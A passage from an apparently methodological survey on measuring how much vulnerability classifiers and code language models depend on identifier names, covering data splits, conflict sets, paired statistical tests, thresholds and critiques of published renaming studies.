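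Splitting a patch pair between the training and test sets can artificially lower the score. If the vulnerable version is in the training set, a classifier that recognises the function will probably mislabel the repaired version as vulnerable. Both versions should go in the same set.

These rules can conflict when applied one at a time. It is simpler to link any two items that are near-copies or share a project, template, commit or patch pair, and to treat all items connected by links as one group. If A shares a commit with B, and B is a near-copy of C, all three stay together. The same rule should cover the data used to choose settings. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, grouped by project both for the final test and for the smaller splits used to choose which layer of the model to read.

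A split by project is also a harder test, which can make the effect of renaming impossible to interpret. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, Chiu (2026) trained simple classifiers on Devign and then replaced every name in the test data with the same token. The score is PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of vulnerable functions.

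| Classifier reads | Split | Guessing | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | random | 0.456 | 0.634 | 0.525 |
| Five measurements, no names | random | 0.456 | 0.638 | 0.550 |
| Single words | by project | 0.426 | 0.423 | 0.444 |
| Five measurements, no names | by project | 0.426 | 0.434 | 0.461 |

Chiu suggests that renaming helped slightly across projects because it removed misleading project-specific names. But the classifiers did no better than guessing before the renaming, so they had no performance above chance for it to reduce. The classifier that didn't read names also improved as much as the one that did.

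The second row suggests that renaming alone may not explain the drop in the first. Its classifier uses measurements such as the number of lines and the depth of nesting, which should not change when names do, yet it lost 0.088, most of the 0.109 that the word-based one lost. Chiu's tool used pattern matching instead of a parser and may have altered something besides names. A classifier that cannot read names is an easy control for any renamed set. If its score changes at all, the experimenter should look for a fault in the tool before interpreting the other results.

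### The conflict set

A conflict set shows which of two features a classifier relies on when they point to different labels. If a function's names can be alarming or reassuring and its code can be vulnerable or safe, there are four kinds of function.

| | Vulnerable code | Safe code |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming names | training | test |
| Reassuring names | test | training |

Names always match the code's behavior in the training data and never match it in the test data, so a classifier that follows the code will score 100% on the test and one that follows the names will score zero. A classifier that calls everything vulnerable will score 50% overall, with all of the vulnerable code right and all of the safe code wrong, so the two groups need separate scores.

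This training data does not indicate which feature is intended. A score of zero therefore shows which feature the classifier picks up more readily, but not that it would still rely on names if the training data contained evidence against them. Real corpora usually contain some of this evidence, because cue and label disagree in a few items. An experimenter testing an existing classifier should leave its training unchanged and build only the two test cells.

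Chen and colleagues did this with file paths. They took the reports for which a model had ranked the right file first, then swapped that file's path with the path of a randomly chosen wrong file, leaving the code of both in place. After the swap, the model ranked the wrong file first in 109 of 172 cases. Without the swap, the random file had come first in only 0.4% of cases. The model trained with shuffled paths ranked the wrong file first after the swap in 2 of 183 cases. The two models were tested on different sets of reports, since each set contains only those the model originally got right, so the comparison is not strict, but the difference is too large for that to matter.

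Accuracy records only which feature won. To measure by how much, an experimenter can use the classifier's probabilities. If it gives an answer probability p, the log-odds of that answer are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. The margin for code over names is the average of two numbers:

- the log-odds of "vulnerable" on vulnerable code with reassuring names,
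- the log-odds of "safe" on safe code with alarming names.

When each cell contains many functions, the experimenter first averages the log-odds within each cell. If a classifier gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.20 in the first cell and "safe" a probability of 0.10 in the second, the log-odds are ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39 and ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20, and the margin is their mean, −1.79. The negative margin means that the classifier follows the names. It favours the answer they suggest by 4 to 1 in the first cell and 9 to 1 in the second, and the margin corresponds to odds of 6 to 1.

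Averaging the two cells cancels a general bias towards one answer. A classifier that gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.90 whatever the input gets +2.20 in the first cell and −2.20 in the second, so its margin is zero. But a few very confident answers can dominate an average of log-odds, so the accuracy in each cell should be reported with it.

The functions in the two test cells should also have about the same length. Repairs often add a check, which makes safe functions longer. A classifier that learned that long functions are safe would get the conflict set right without following the code, and its margin would look like evidence that it had learned the concept. The new names should also match in length, since `checked` and `unchecked` differ by two characters at each occurrence.

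With more than two features, an experimenter can give each one a numerical strength, similar to a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts the margin between those features. If the margin is 1.8 for function names over the code and 0.5 for comments over the code, then the margin for function names over comments should be about 1.3, which a third conflict set can test. A probe and a fine-tuned model may rank the same features differently, so the strengths need to be measured separately for each way of building a classifier.

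### Counting flips in both directions

The accuracy gap is a net figure in which newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones, so a report should also count how many answers changed.

| | Right on renamed | Wrong on renamed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on original | 370 | 60 | 430 |
| Wrong on original | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Total | 395 | 105 | 500 |

Renaming lowered accuracy from 86% to 79%, a net loss of 35 correctly classified functions. But it changed 85 predictions (17%), 60 from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right.

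McNemar's test checks whether the two kinds of flip are too unequal to be chance. It ignores the 415 functions where nothing changed. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) ≈ 14.4.

If renaming were equally likely to spoil an answer and to correct one, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and 14.4 only about once in 7,000 tests. The same net loss is weaker evidence when more answers flip in both directions. If renaming spoiled 105 answers and corrected 70, accuracy would still fall by 7 points, but the statistic would be 7.0.

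The formula is an approximation for large counts. When there are few flips, an exact version of the test calculates the probability directly, as for a run of coin tosses. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 8 flips one way and 1 the other. The formula gives a probability of about 2% for a result this uneven, while the exact test gives about 4%.

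The margin of error for the net loss should also use the pairing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing it from the differences on individual questions. For the 500 functions, this gives a loss of 7 points with a 95% interval of ±3.6. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of functions would give a wider interval of ±4.7. The paired interval is narrower because some functions are hard in both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the differences.

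Patch pairs should be scored by pair, using the four outcomes that Ding and colleagues define: both right, both called vulnerable, both called safe, and both wrong with the labels reversed. StarCoder2, a language model for code that they fine-tuned on PrimeVul, was right on 97% of all test functions, most of which were safe. On the 564 patch pairs, its published percentages correspond to 13 pairs with both right, 46 with both called vulnerable, 498 with both called safe and 7 reversed. It gave different answers to the two versions in only 20 pairs, and getting 13 of those right is consistent with guessing. Counting these outcomes before and after renaming shows whether a classifier has stopped telling the two versions apart or has only become more inclined to one answer.

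### Projects, repeated renamings and repeated runs

McNemar's test assumes that the functions are independent of each other, which is rarely true of code. If a project uses one helper function everywhere, renaming it may flip many answers at once, and these flips amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Miller gives a standard error that allows for this. Each function gets a score d, which is −1 if its answer changed from right to wrong, +1 if it changed from wrong to right and 0 if it didn't change. The overall average is subtracted from each d, and the results are added up within each project. Dividing the square root of the sum of the squared project totals by the number of functions gives the standard error.

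Suppose the 500 functions come from 20 projects with 25 each. One project has a net loss of 20 functions, fifteen lose one each and four lose none. The total is still 35, but the standard error is now 3.8 points instead of 1.8. The 95% interval runs from a small gain to a loss of about 14 points, so the data are now consistent with renaming having no general effect. With so few projects, even this interval is rough. Miller found a similar correction on real data. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

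As a simpler check, *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) also reports how many tasks gained and how many lost, because its McNemar's test uses 500 pairs of runs from only 100 tasks. Another simple check is to leave out one project at a time, as Chen and colleagues did. In a larger set of 500 reports, 231 came from Django. Excluding them increased the loss from misleading paths from 17.1 to 19.5 points, so Django was not the source of the effect.

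Random renaming adds another kind of repetition, because ten renamings of one program are still one program. They show how much its result depends on the choice of names, but counting them as ten programs makes the confidence interval far too narrow. The usual solution is to average each program's results before comparing programs. Chen and colleagues drew ten sets of replacement paths and used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recomputes the result. They resampled both the reports and the sets of paths to account for chance in each. The loss ranged from 19.7 to 24.7 points depending on the set, with an average of 21.8 and a 95% interval from 16.8 to 27.1. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can resample whole groups in this way.

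Some studies count a program as correct only if the classifier is right on every renaming. This is a different measure from average accuracy across renamings, and it can never be higher. If each program has ten renamings and the classifier has an independent 80% chance of being right on each, it will be right on all ten for only about 11% of programs.

A language model that samples its answers may also give different answers to the same input. The experimenter should therefore run the original set twice and count how many answers flip. If 12% flip without any renaming, a flip rate of 17% with renaming is much weaker evidence that renaming has an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Asking each question several times and averaging the results also reduces the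 noise. In one of Miller's examples, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance.

### Thresholds and rankings

Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and call a function vulnerable if the score is above 0.5. Renaming can move all the scores without changing their order. Suppose four vulnerable and four safe functions get these scores, and renaming halves each one:

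| | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Renamed | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.5, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% because the classifier now labels every function safe. It still separates the two classes as well as before, since every vulnerable function scores higher than every safe one. The AUROC is therefore 1 in both rows, and a threshold of 0.25 would restore perfect accuracy.

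Users of a tool already deployed with a fixed threshold would notice the fall in accuracy, but the AUROC is the better guide to what the classifier learned. A report should give both, along with the accuracy at a threshold chosen on separate renamed validation data, because choosing the threshold on the test data would make the classifier look better than it is.

Another option is to set the threshold by the false-alarm rate. Ding and colleagues let the classifier flag at most 0.5% of safe functions, then measure the share of vulnerable functions it misses. CodeBERT had an accuracy of 95.6% on BigVul but missed 82% of the vulnerable functions at that threshold. Setting the threshold separately for original and renamed code makes their miss rates comparable under the same limit on false alarms.

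Language models that give written answers also have a decision threshold, although nobody set it. Wiryadi asked five models whether each function in a patch pair was vulnerable. The models gave the same answer for both functions in 72% to 97% of pairs, although the underlying probabilities usually differed. Experimenters should record these probabilities where the model's developer makes them available, because a written "yes" or "no" can stay the same after a large shift in probability or flip after a small one.

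### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a test with a renamed set:

- the corpus and its version, with the number of programs, projects and patch pairs in the training and test data;
- the rule for grouping related programs, the method for finding copies, and the number of copies removed;
- which names the tool replaced, where the new names came from, how many random renamings each program received, and one program printed before and after;
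- how many labels a person checked after the rewrite and how many were wrong, and how many programs of each class the tool failed on;
- the scores for all four combinations of training and test data, or a reason for leaving some out, with the number of training runs and the spread between them;
- the scores of the best constant answer, a word-count classifier and a classifier that cannot read names, on the same items;
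- the flips in each direction, separately for vulnerable and safe functions, and the flips between two runs on unchanged code if the model samples its answers;
- a 95% interval that allows for projects, and the result without the largest project;
- the AUROC, the accuracy at the original threshold, and the accuracy at a threshold chosen on renamed validation data;
- for a conflict set, the accuracy in each of the two cells and the margin in log-odds;
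- the main comparison and the smallest gap that would matter, both fixed before the test, and the number of other comparisons made;
- the classifier's score for every program in every version, so that others can repeat the analysis.

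## How far scores fall when names are removed

Removing names from code can lower a model's score by more than 40 points, leave it almost unchanged or raise it. The effect depends mostly on the task. Summarizing a program requires knowing what it is for, and sometimes only the names show that. Predicting a program's output usually doesn't require the names, because the output doesn't normally depend on them. Vulnerability detection should be more like predicting output, since a buffer overflow depends on how the program behaves, but names become useful when the classifier is given only part of the program.

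### Summarising code

Le and colleagues asked four language models to summarise Python code before and after replacing its names. The first dataset, ClassEval, contains classes (bundles of data and the functions that use it) like those in everyday software, including one that implements the game Minesweeper. The second, LiveCodeBench, contains solutions to programming competition problems. GPT-4o graded the summaries, and the researchers converted its grades to a scale from 0 to 100.

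| Code summarised | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

On average, scores fell by 18.6 points for whole classes, 10.0 for single methods and 3.4 for competition code. In the paper's text, the drop for competition code is less than three points, apparently because Llama 4's score after renaming appears there as 80.2 instead of the table's 78.2.

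Le and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much information the original names carry. A typical variable name has about eight characters in ClassEval but only two in LiveCodeBench, where removing names like `a` and `n` loses little information. GPT-4o recognised the Minesweeper game when the code had its original names, but when they were removed it described line by line how the program updates a grid.

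That second description may be accurate, though incomplete. But the grader is prompted to compare each summary with a reference, and a summary that never mentions Minesweeper will lose points if the reference does. The fall in scores therefore shows how much the names reveal about a program's purpose, but not necessarily that the model misread the code. GPT-4o also graded its own summaries. A grader may score its own writing higher, but that bias would presumably affect both versions, so it doesn't explain why GPT-4o's scores fell furthest.

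The paper's example of a stable summary is less convincing than the averages. Models correctly summarise a function that turns a string into a palindrome, whether or not its variables have their original names. But the printed function is called `makeSmallestPalindrome`, and if that name stayed in place, a model could have inferred the function's purpose from it.

### Finding code from a description

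*CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests code search, including searches for functions that depend on code defined elsewhere. It pairs 1,245 C and C++ functions from 45 projects with English descriptions, and a model has to rank the functions by how well they match a description. The researchers replaced the names in the code with either random names or neutral placeholders such as `func_a` and `class_d`, which still show what kind of thing each name refers to. The table shows how often two of the models ranked the right function first.

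| Function relies on | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard library only | Voyage-code-3 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| Standard library only | OpenAI-text-embedding-large | 71.7% | 59.9% | 48.9% |
| Custom data types | Voyage-code-3 | 85.9% | 68.2% | 56.8% |
| Custom data types | OpenAI-text-embedding-large | 71.9% | 25.0% | 19.2% |
| Helper functions, included | Voyage-code-3 | 74.4% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
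| Helper functions, included | OpenAI-text-embedding-large | 66.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

When placeholders replaced the names, the OpenAI model's score fell 12 points on functions that use only the standard library and 47 points on those with custom types. Wang and colleagues conclude that search models depend on surface wording rather than on what the code does. The first two rows support this best, because those functions need no definitions from the rest of the project.

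For the other groups, lost information could instead explain the drop. The language models that wrote the descriptions saw the definitions of the custom types and helper functions, so a description can mention things that the function itself conveyed only through a name. With placeholders, Voyage-code-3's ranking score (NDCG, on a scale of 0 to 100) fell by 39 points when helper functions were separated from the functions that call them, and by 25 points when each function came with its helpers. The comparison is rough because the test with separate helpers also counts them as correct answers.

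Wang and colleagues also trained an older model, CodeT5+, on functions with placeholder names. They measured it by mean reciprocal rank, in which a search scores 100 points if the right function comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third and so on. On functions that use only the standard library, training cut the gap between original and placeholder names from 18.7 points to 1.8. On functions with custom types, a gap of 22 points remained. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore nearly closed the gap for CodeT5+ on standard-library functions, although the paper says it cannot close such gaps. A second model, OASIS, started with a small gap on standard-library functions and gained little from training.

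### Recognising an algorithm

Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, tested a task closer to vulnerability detection, since the answer is a label for a single function. They gave three language models Java methods from open-source projects and asked whether each method implemented a given algorithm from a set of seven, such as bubble sort or binary search. The models rated each method from 0 to 4, and ratings at or above a fixed threshold counted as "yes". The researchers then gave every identifier a random name and repeated the test.

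| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.77 |

Neumüller and colleagues write that recall fell by 4 to 5 points in all three models, but their table shows a rise for Llama. Precision and F1 rose for all three. The researchers suggest that misleading names had caused false alarms, for example when a method called "sort" did something other than bubble sort.

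The way the dataset was built makes this plausible. Its creators searched a large collection of Java code with text patterns, and human judges then separated the real implementations from the false matches. Many of the negative examples therefore probably contain the right words but the wrong algorithm, like the safe half of a conflict set. If the negatives had been chosen at random, removing the names might have lowered precision.

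A general drop in the ratings could also explain part of the result, since it would tend to raise precision and lower recall. GPT-4o mini and Mixtral fit that pattern, but Llama's recall rose, which such a drop could not have caused.

### Fixing bugs in whole projects

Coding agents are language models that can search a project, run commands and edit files. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other requests from Python projects. They replaced each project's own names, including file paths, with other plausible words, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent saw only the new names, and a translation layer changed its commands back to the original names before they ran.

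| Model | Solved, original names | Solved, new names | Change in number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | +63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | +33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | +112% |

Renaming lowered scores more than reordering definitions within files (0.8 to 3.4 points) or rewriting the code near the bug (1.2 to 2.8 points). It also made the agents take more actions even when they succeeded. With all the changes applied together, one agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, and produced the same repair.

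Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' memory of well-known projects. Before showing the models any code, they tested whether each one could recall task details missing from the prompt. Every model did so for more than 65% of the tasks. As a control, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 17.27% of them on the original projects and the same share with all the changes applied, which they take as evidence that the changes do not make the tasks inherently harder.

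The control is a good idea, but it has too few successes to support that conclusion. A rate of 17.27% means 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, all the changes together lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by about a quarter, from 46.8% to 35.6%. A similar relative drop on the newer tasks would mean losing fewer than five of those 19, and random variation could easily hide a change that small.

GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash appear to be the newest models with published results on tasks like these. No results seem to exist for models released in the second half of 2026, apart from the readability test with GPT-6.1 Sol. The figures therefore describe older models, and the losses may differ in current ones.

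### Translating code and checking hardware

Translating a program should require little knowledge of its names, because a translator can copy a meaningless name across. Wen and colleagues asked seven models to translate programs for 164 small problems into Python and ran tests on the results. They averaged the scores over five kinds of obfuscation, two of which rename identifiers. GPT-4.1's score fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, while Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. Weaker models' scores varied more, with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B falling from 71.8% to 59.6% and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B rising from 53.9% to 67.2%.

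The averages do not isolate the effect of names. The prompt told the model to match the function signature that the tests required, so the prompt probably still contained the function's original name. A name like `is_palindrome` would undo much of the effect of the renaming.

Averages like these can also hide changes in individual results. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two models that write checks for hardware designs. Renaming lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy by only 1.0 point, but 10.2% of its previously correct results became wrong. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy rose by 9.8 points, even though 19.5% of its previously correct results became wrong.

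Adding redundant parentheses, which changes no names, reversed even more of the correct results, 21.8% for the first model and 27.0% for the second. Some of the reversals after renaming may therefore come from a general sensitivity to changes in the text.

### Predicting a program's output

Renaming should not affect how well a model predicts what a program returns for a given input. But in a preliminary experiment with a model they do not name, Le and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. When one correct answer in three attempts was enough, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 83.3% on ClassEval and from 97.9% to 80.1% on LiveCodeBench.

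Their main experiment used the same four models as the summaries and four kinds of replacement name. They kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the models, in percentage points.

| Replacement names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered placeholders | −3.7 | −7.0 |
| Visually ambiguous tokens | −9.3 | −14.1 |
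| Terms from an unrelated field | −1.8 | −9.4 |
| Misleading names | −4.0 | −3.2 |

Scores fell most when names were replaced with ambiguous tokens, but that may be because models mix the tokens up. Ordinary placeholders lowered scores by about half as much or less, and they are a fairer measure of the effect of removing names.

The paper's text overstates the LiveCodeBench drops shown in its table. It describes double-digit drops for nearly all models, with reductions of more than 20% to 30% in several settings. In the table, 6 of the 16 combinations of model and naming scheme lost ten points or more. Only one, Llama 4 with ambiguous tokens, lost more than 20, falling from 80.2% to 56.4%.

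The sample behind these figures is small, and its exact size is uncertain. If each of the 37 classes counts equally, one class is worth 2.7 points, so most of the ClassEval averages amount to one or two classes. For LiveCodeBench, the paper describes 96 programs with results averaged over five runs. But every LiveCodeBench score in the main table equals a whole number out of 147, rounded down, which would be very unlikely if the scores were averaged that way. They look more like single counts over 147 items.

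Le and colleagues also tested whether the models were recalling answers. They gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with ambiguous tokens and 2 times with misleading names. For Llama 4, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These counts are small, but they are direct evidence that familiar names can trigger a remembered answer, and they suggest that some of the original accuracy came from memory.

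### Does a smaller drop make a better benchmark?

Le and colleagues released the renamed classes as a benchmark called ClassEval-Obf. They argue that it measures reasoning about execution more reliably than ClassEval because scores drop less on it, mostly by 3 to 7 points.

The drops reported for ClassEval-Obf can't be shown to be smaller than those on ClassEval, because there is no separate drop on ClassEval to compare them with. Each reported drop is the difference between a model's scores on the original classes and on the renamed ones, which the main experiment had already measured. Averaged over the four kinds of name, the drops in that experiment were 3.8 points for GPT-4o, 6.2 for Qwen3-Coder, 6.7 for DeepSeek V3 and 2.1 for Llama 4.

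Renaming ClassEval-Obf a second time would probably lower scores only slightly, even for a model that depends heavily on names, because the first renaming already removed the informative ones. A small drop would therefore be weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on names.

The paper also says that ClassEval-Obf reduces inflated performance gaps. If this means gaps between models, the results do not support it. The best and worst models were 16.0 points apart on the original classes and 14.7 to 18.0 points apart on the four renamed versions. The benchmark could still be useful, but showing that it is better would require evidence that its scores predict how well models handle unfamiliar code.

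### A larger test, and one model that fell much further

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested how well 14 models predict the output of short Python functions from the CruxEval benchmark. They drew replacement names at random from 50 popular Python projects, favoring common names, so the new names looked normal but had nothing to do with the function. In a separate test, they kept the names and changed the structure, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops.

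All 14 models lost accuracy after renaming, by 4.3 points on average. The loss was statistically significant for six of them. The table shows the three commercial models and two of the open ones.

| Model | Original | Renamed | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 66.1% | 57.9% |
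| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1% | 61.3% | 61.7% |

GPT-5.2 lost 23 points, while the other models lost an average of 2.8. But GPT-5.2's score also fell in tests in the same paper that left the names in place. It fell to 79.6% when the researchers kept the functions and changed only the inputs, and to 76.2% on the original functions and inputs when a longer prompt told it to keep track of data types and errors. Its 23-point loss therefore may not mean that it relies on names far more than Gemini 3 Pro does.

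That last fall happened without any change to the code, so the 23 points are not a reliable measure of how much the model depends on names. GPT-5.2 may have memorised the benchmark so closely that any change, even to the prompt, disrupts its recall. Or the run that scored 99.2% may have used different settings from the others. Repeating the original test would help to distinguish these explanations. If the new score were near 76%, the first run would be the outlier.

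### Comparing models with people

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small open models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the outputs of the same 20 functions in Python and JavaScript. The table shows the share of correct answers for the students and the three best models.

| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
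|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |

Uninformative names hardly affected the scores of the students or the two best models. Misleading names lowered those two models' scores by 11 to 12 points but the students' by only about 2. The other four models scored below 14% in every version, which is too low to show much about the effect of names.

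The absolute scores of people and models are not comparable, because the model scores are averages over 21 prompts, some of which sharply limited how much the model could write before answering. The changes in score between naming schemes are more informative, although 20 functions is a small sample.

The most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original ones (40.5%). The paper interprets this as a sign that experts reason from a program's structure. But 55.6% is consistent with 15 correct answers out of 27, and with so few answers the improvement could easily be chance.

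### What predicts a large fall

The best predictor of how far scores fall is whether the rest of the input contains the information that the names supplied. This explains why search models lose less on self-contained functions than on functions with custom types. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, where names mattered less to models inferring a variable's type if nearby code showed the type. In vulnerability detection, renaming should therefore lower scores more on functions cut out of their projects than on complete programs, even for a classifier that reads the code well.

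Descriptive names predict a large fall in scores only when the task is about the code's purpose. Removing names affected summaries much more on ClassEval, where names are descriptive, than on LiveCodeBench, where they are short. In output prediction, accuracy fell more on LiveCodeBench (8.4 points) than on ClassEval (4.7 points), averaged over all models and kinds of name. Memorization may be part of the reason, since the two models that most often repeated old outputs on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o and Llama 4, also lost the most accuracy there. This evidence is weak because it comes from only four models.

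A model's original score is a poor predictor of how many points it will lose. All four models scored between 86 and 88 on class summaries with the original names, but between 59 and 77 without them. A model's loss on one task is also a poor guide to its loss on another. GPT-4o lost far more than DeepSeek V3 on class summaries (28.6 points against 11.0) but less on ClassEval output prediction (3.8 against 6.7). Measuring how much a vulnerability classifier depends on names therefore requires testing that classifier on vulnerability detection.

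## Why a score falls: lost cue, unfamiliar input or misleading name

Suppose a vulnerability classifier gets 90% of functions right with their original names and 75% with new ones. It may have been relying on the names instead of the code, but several other causes can produce the same fall, and telling them apart takes further tests.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

The table applies each explanation to `log_user_bad`, the C function that copies a name into a 16-character buffer without checking its length.

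| Explanation | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded cue | The classifier relied on "bad", though `strcpy` and the number 16 were enough | Accuracy falls even on functions whose code settles the label |
| Lost information | The function calls `check_length`, defined elsewhere, and the new name hides what that does | Accuracy falls only where the code leaves the label open, and retraining recovers little |
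| Unfamiliar input | The classifier has never seen a name like `func412` | Other harmless edits lower accuracy too, and training on renamed code restores it |
| Misleading name | The new name is `log_user_checked` | Errors lean towards the label that the name suggests, and placeholders do less harm |
| Side effect | The new names push the end of the function past the input limit | A classifier that cannot read names may lose accuracy too |

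Several of these causes can apply at once, and wrong labels introduced by the rewrite can lower the score further. Each cause needs its own remedy. A classifier that relied on an unneeded cue needs different training, while one that lost information even an expert reviewer would struggle without needs more of the surrounding program as input.

### What retraining can separate

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem early. To find out which parts of an image a classifier depends on, they blanked out some pixels and measured the drop in accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed that this drop can be misleading. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value cut the accuracy of a network trained on normal images from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the blanked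 images reached 63.53%.

The same comparison works for code. Write A(o,r) for the accuracy of a classifier trained on original code and tested on renamed code, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

fall = A(o,o) − A(o,r) = [A(o,o) − A(r,r)] + [A(r,r) − A(o,r)].

The first bracket is the accuracy lost even after retraining, and the second is the accuracy that retraining recovers. For the images, retraining recovers 63.0 of the 76.2 points lost, leaving 13.2. Most of the useful information was still in the images, but the first network could not use it because they looked so different from the ones it was trained on.

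Retraining does not show whether a score fell because the classifier lost a cue it didn't need or because the input was unfamiliar, since accuracy recovers in both cases. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out that a retrained model may also exploit information that the original model never used. On Juliet, for example, a classifier retrained without names could learn the `static void` pattern and recover its whole score without learning anything about buffers.

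One of their remedies is to freeze most of the network and retrain only its final layer, which keeps the test closer to the original model. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes also makes this about a hundred times faster than full retraining. An experimenter could do the same with a fine-tuned code classifier.

A few examples of the altered data can be enough to learn something. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models trained on natural language inference and briefly continued their training on altered sentences. They distinguish three outcomes:

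- The model improves on the altered data and keeps its original score, which suggests that its first training data lacked variety.
- Neither score changes, which points to a weakness in the model itself.
- The original score falls, which suggests that the two datasets conflict in some way.

Adding "and false is not true" to a sentence lowered the models' accuracy, but training one model on only 100 such examples closed more than 90% of the gap. Further training hardly helped with spelling errors. On a test of numerical reasoning, the models caught up quickly with training but got worse at the original task. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules scored over 80% on that test, so the models had probably learned its shortcuts rather than arithmetic. A classifier that recovers quickly when trained on renamed code could likewise be using a cue that the renaming left in.

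### Missing names and wrong names

Shen and colleagues built their renaming framework, Face/Off, to separate the effect of missing names from that of wrong ones. They gave language models the same code with its original names, with placeholders, or with names from a donor program. In one task, the model judged whether a single description matched the code. In another, it chose between the correct description and the donor program's.

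| Model | Task | Original names | Placeholders | Donor names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | accept or reject | 78.27% | 67.61% | 57.16% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | choose | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| LLaMA3 70B | accept or reject | 93.96% | 87.56% | 70.61% |
| LLaMA3 70B | choose | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | accept or reject | 90.52% | 85.26% | 73.08% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | choose | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
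| GPT-4o-mini | accept or reject | 88.26% | 79.73% | 67.89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | choose | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

With placeholders, GPT-4o-mini lost 8.5 points when it had to accept or reject a description and none when it had to choose between two. It rejected every wrong description in both versions, so the loss came entirely from right descriptions, whose acceptance rate fell from 76.5% to 59.5%. This is much like what happens when a classifier's scores fall below a fixed threshold, which isn't needed when choosing between two descriptions.

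The choice is also easy because the donor's description is about an unrelated program. A rough idea of the topic is enough, and the library names still in the code may supply it. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have scored 98.98% with placeholders without following the code in detail. Since the model could do this task without the original names, the fall to 76.11% must come from the donor names themselves.

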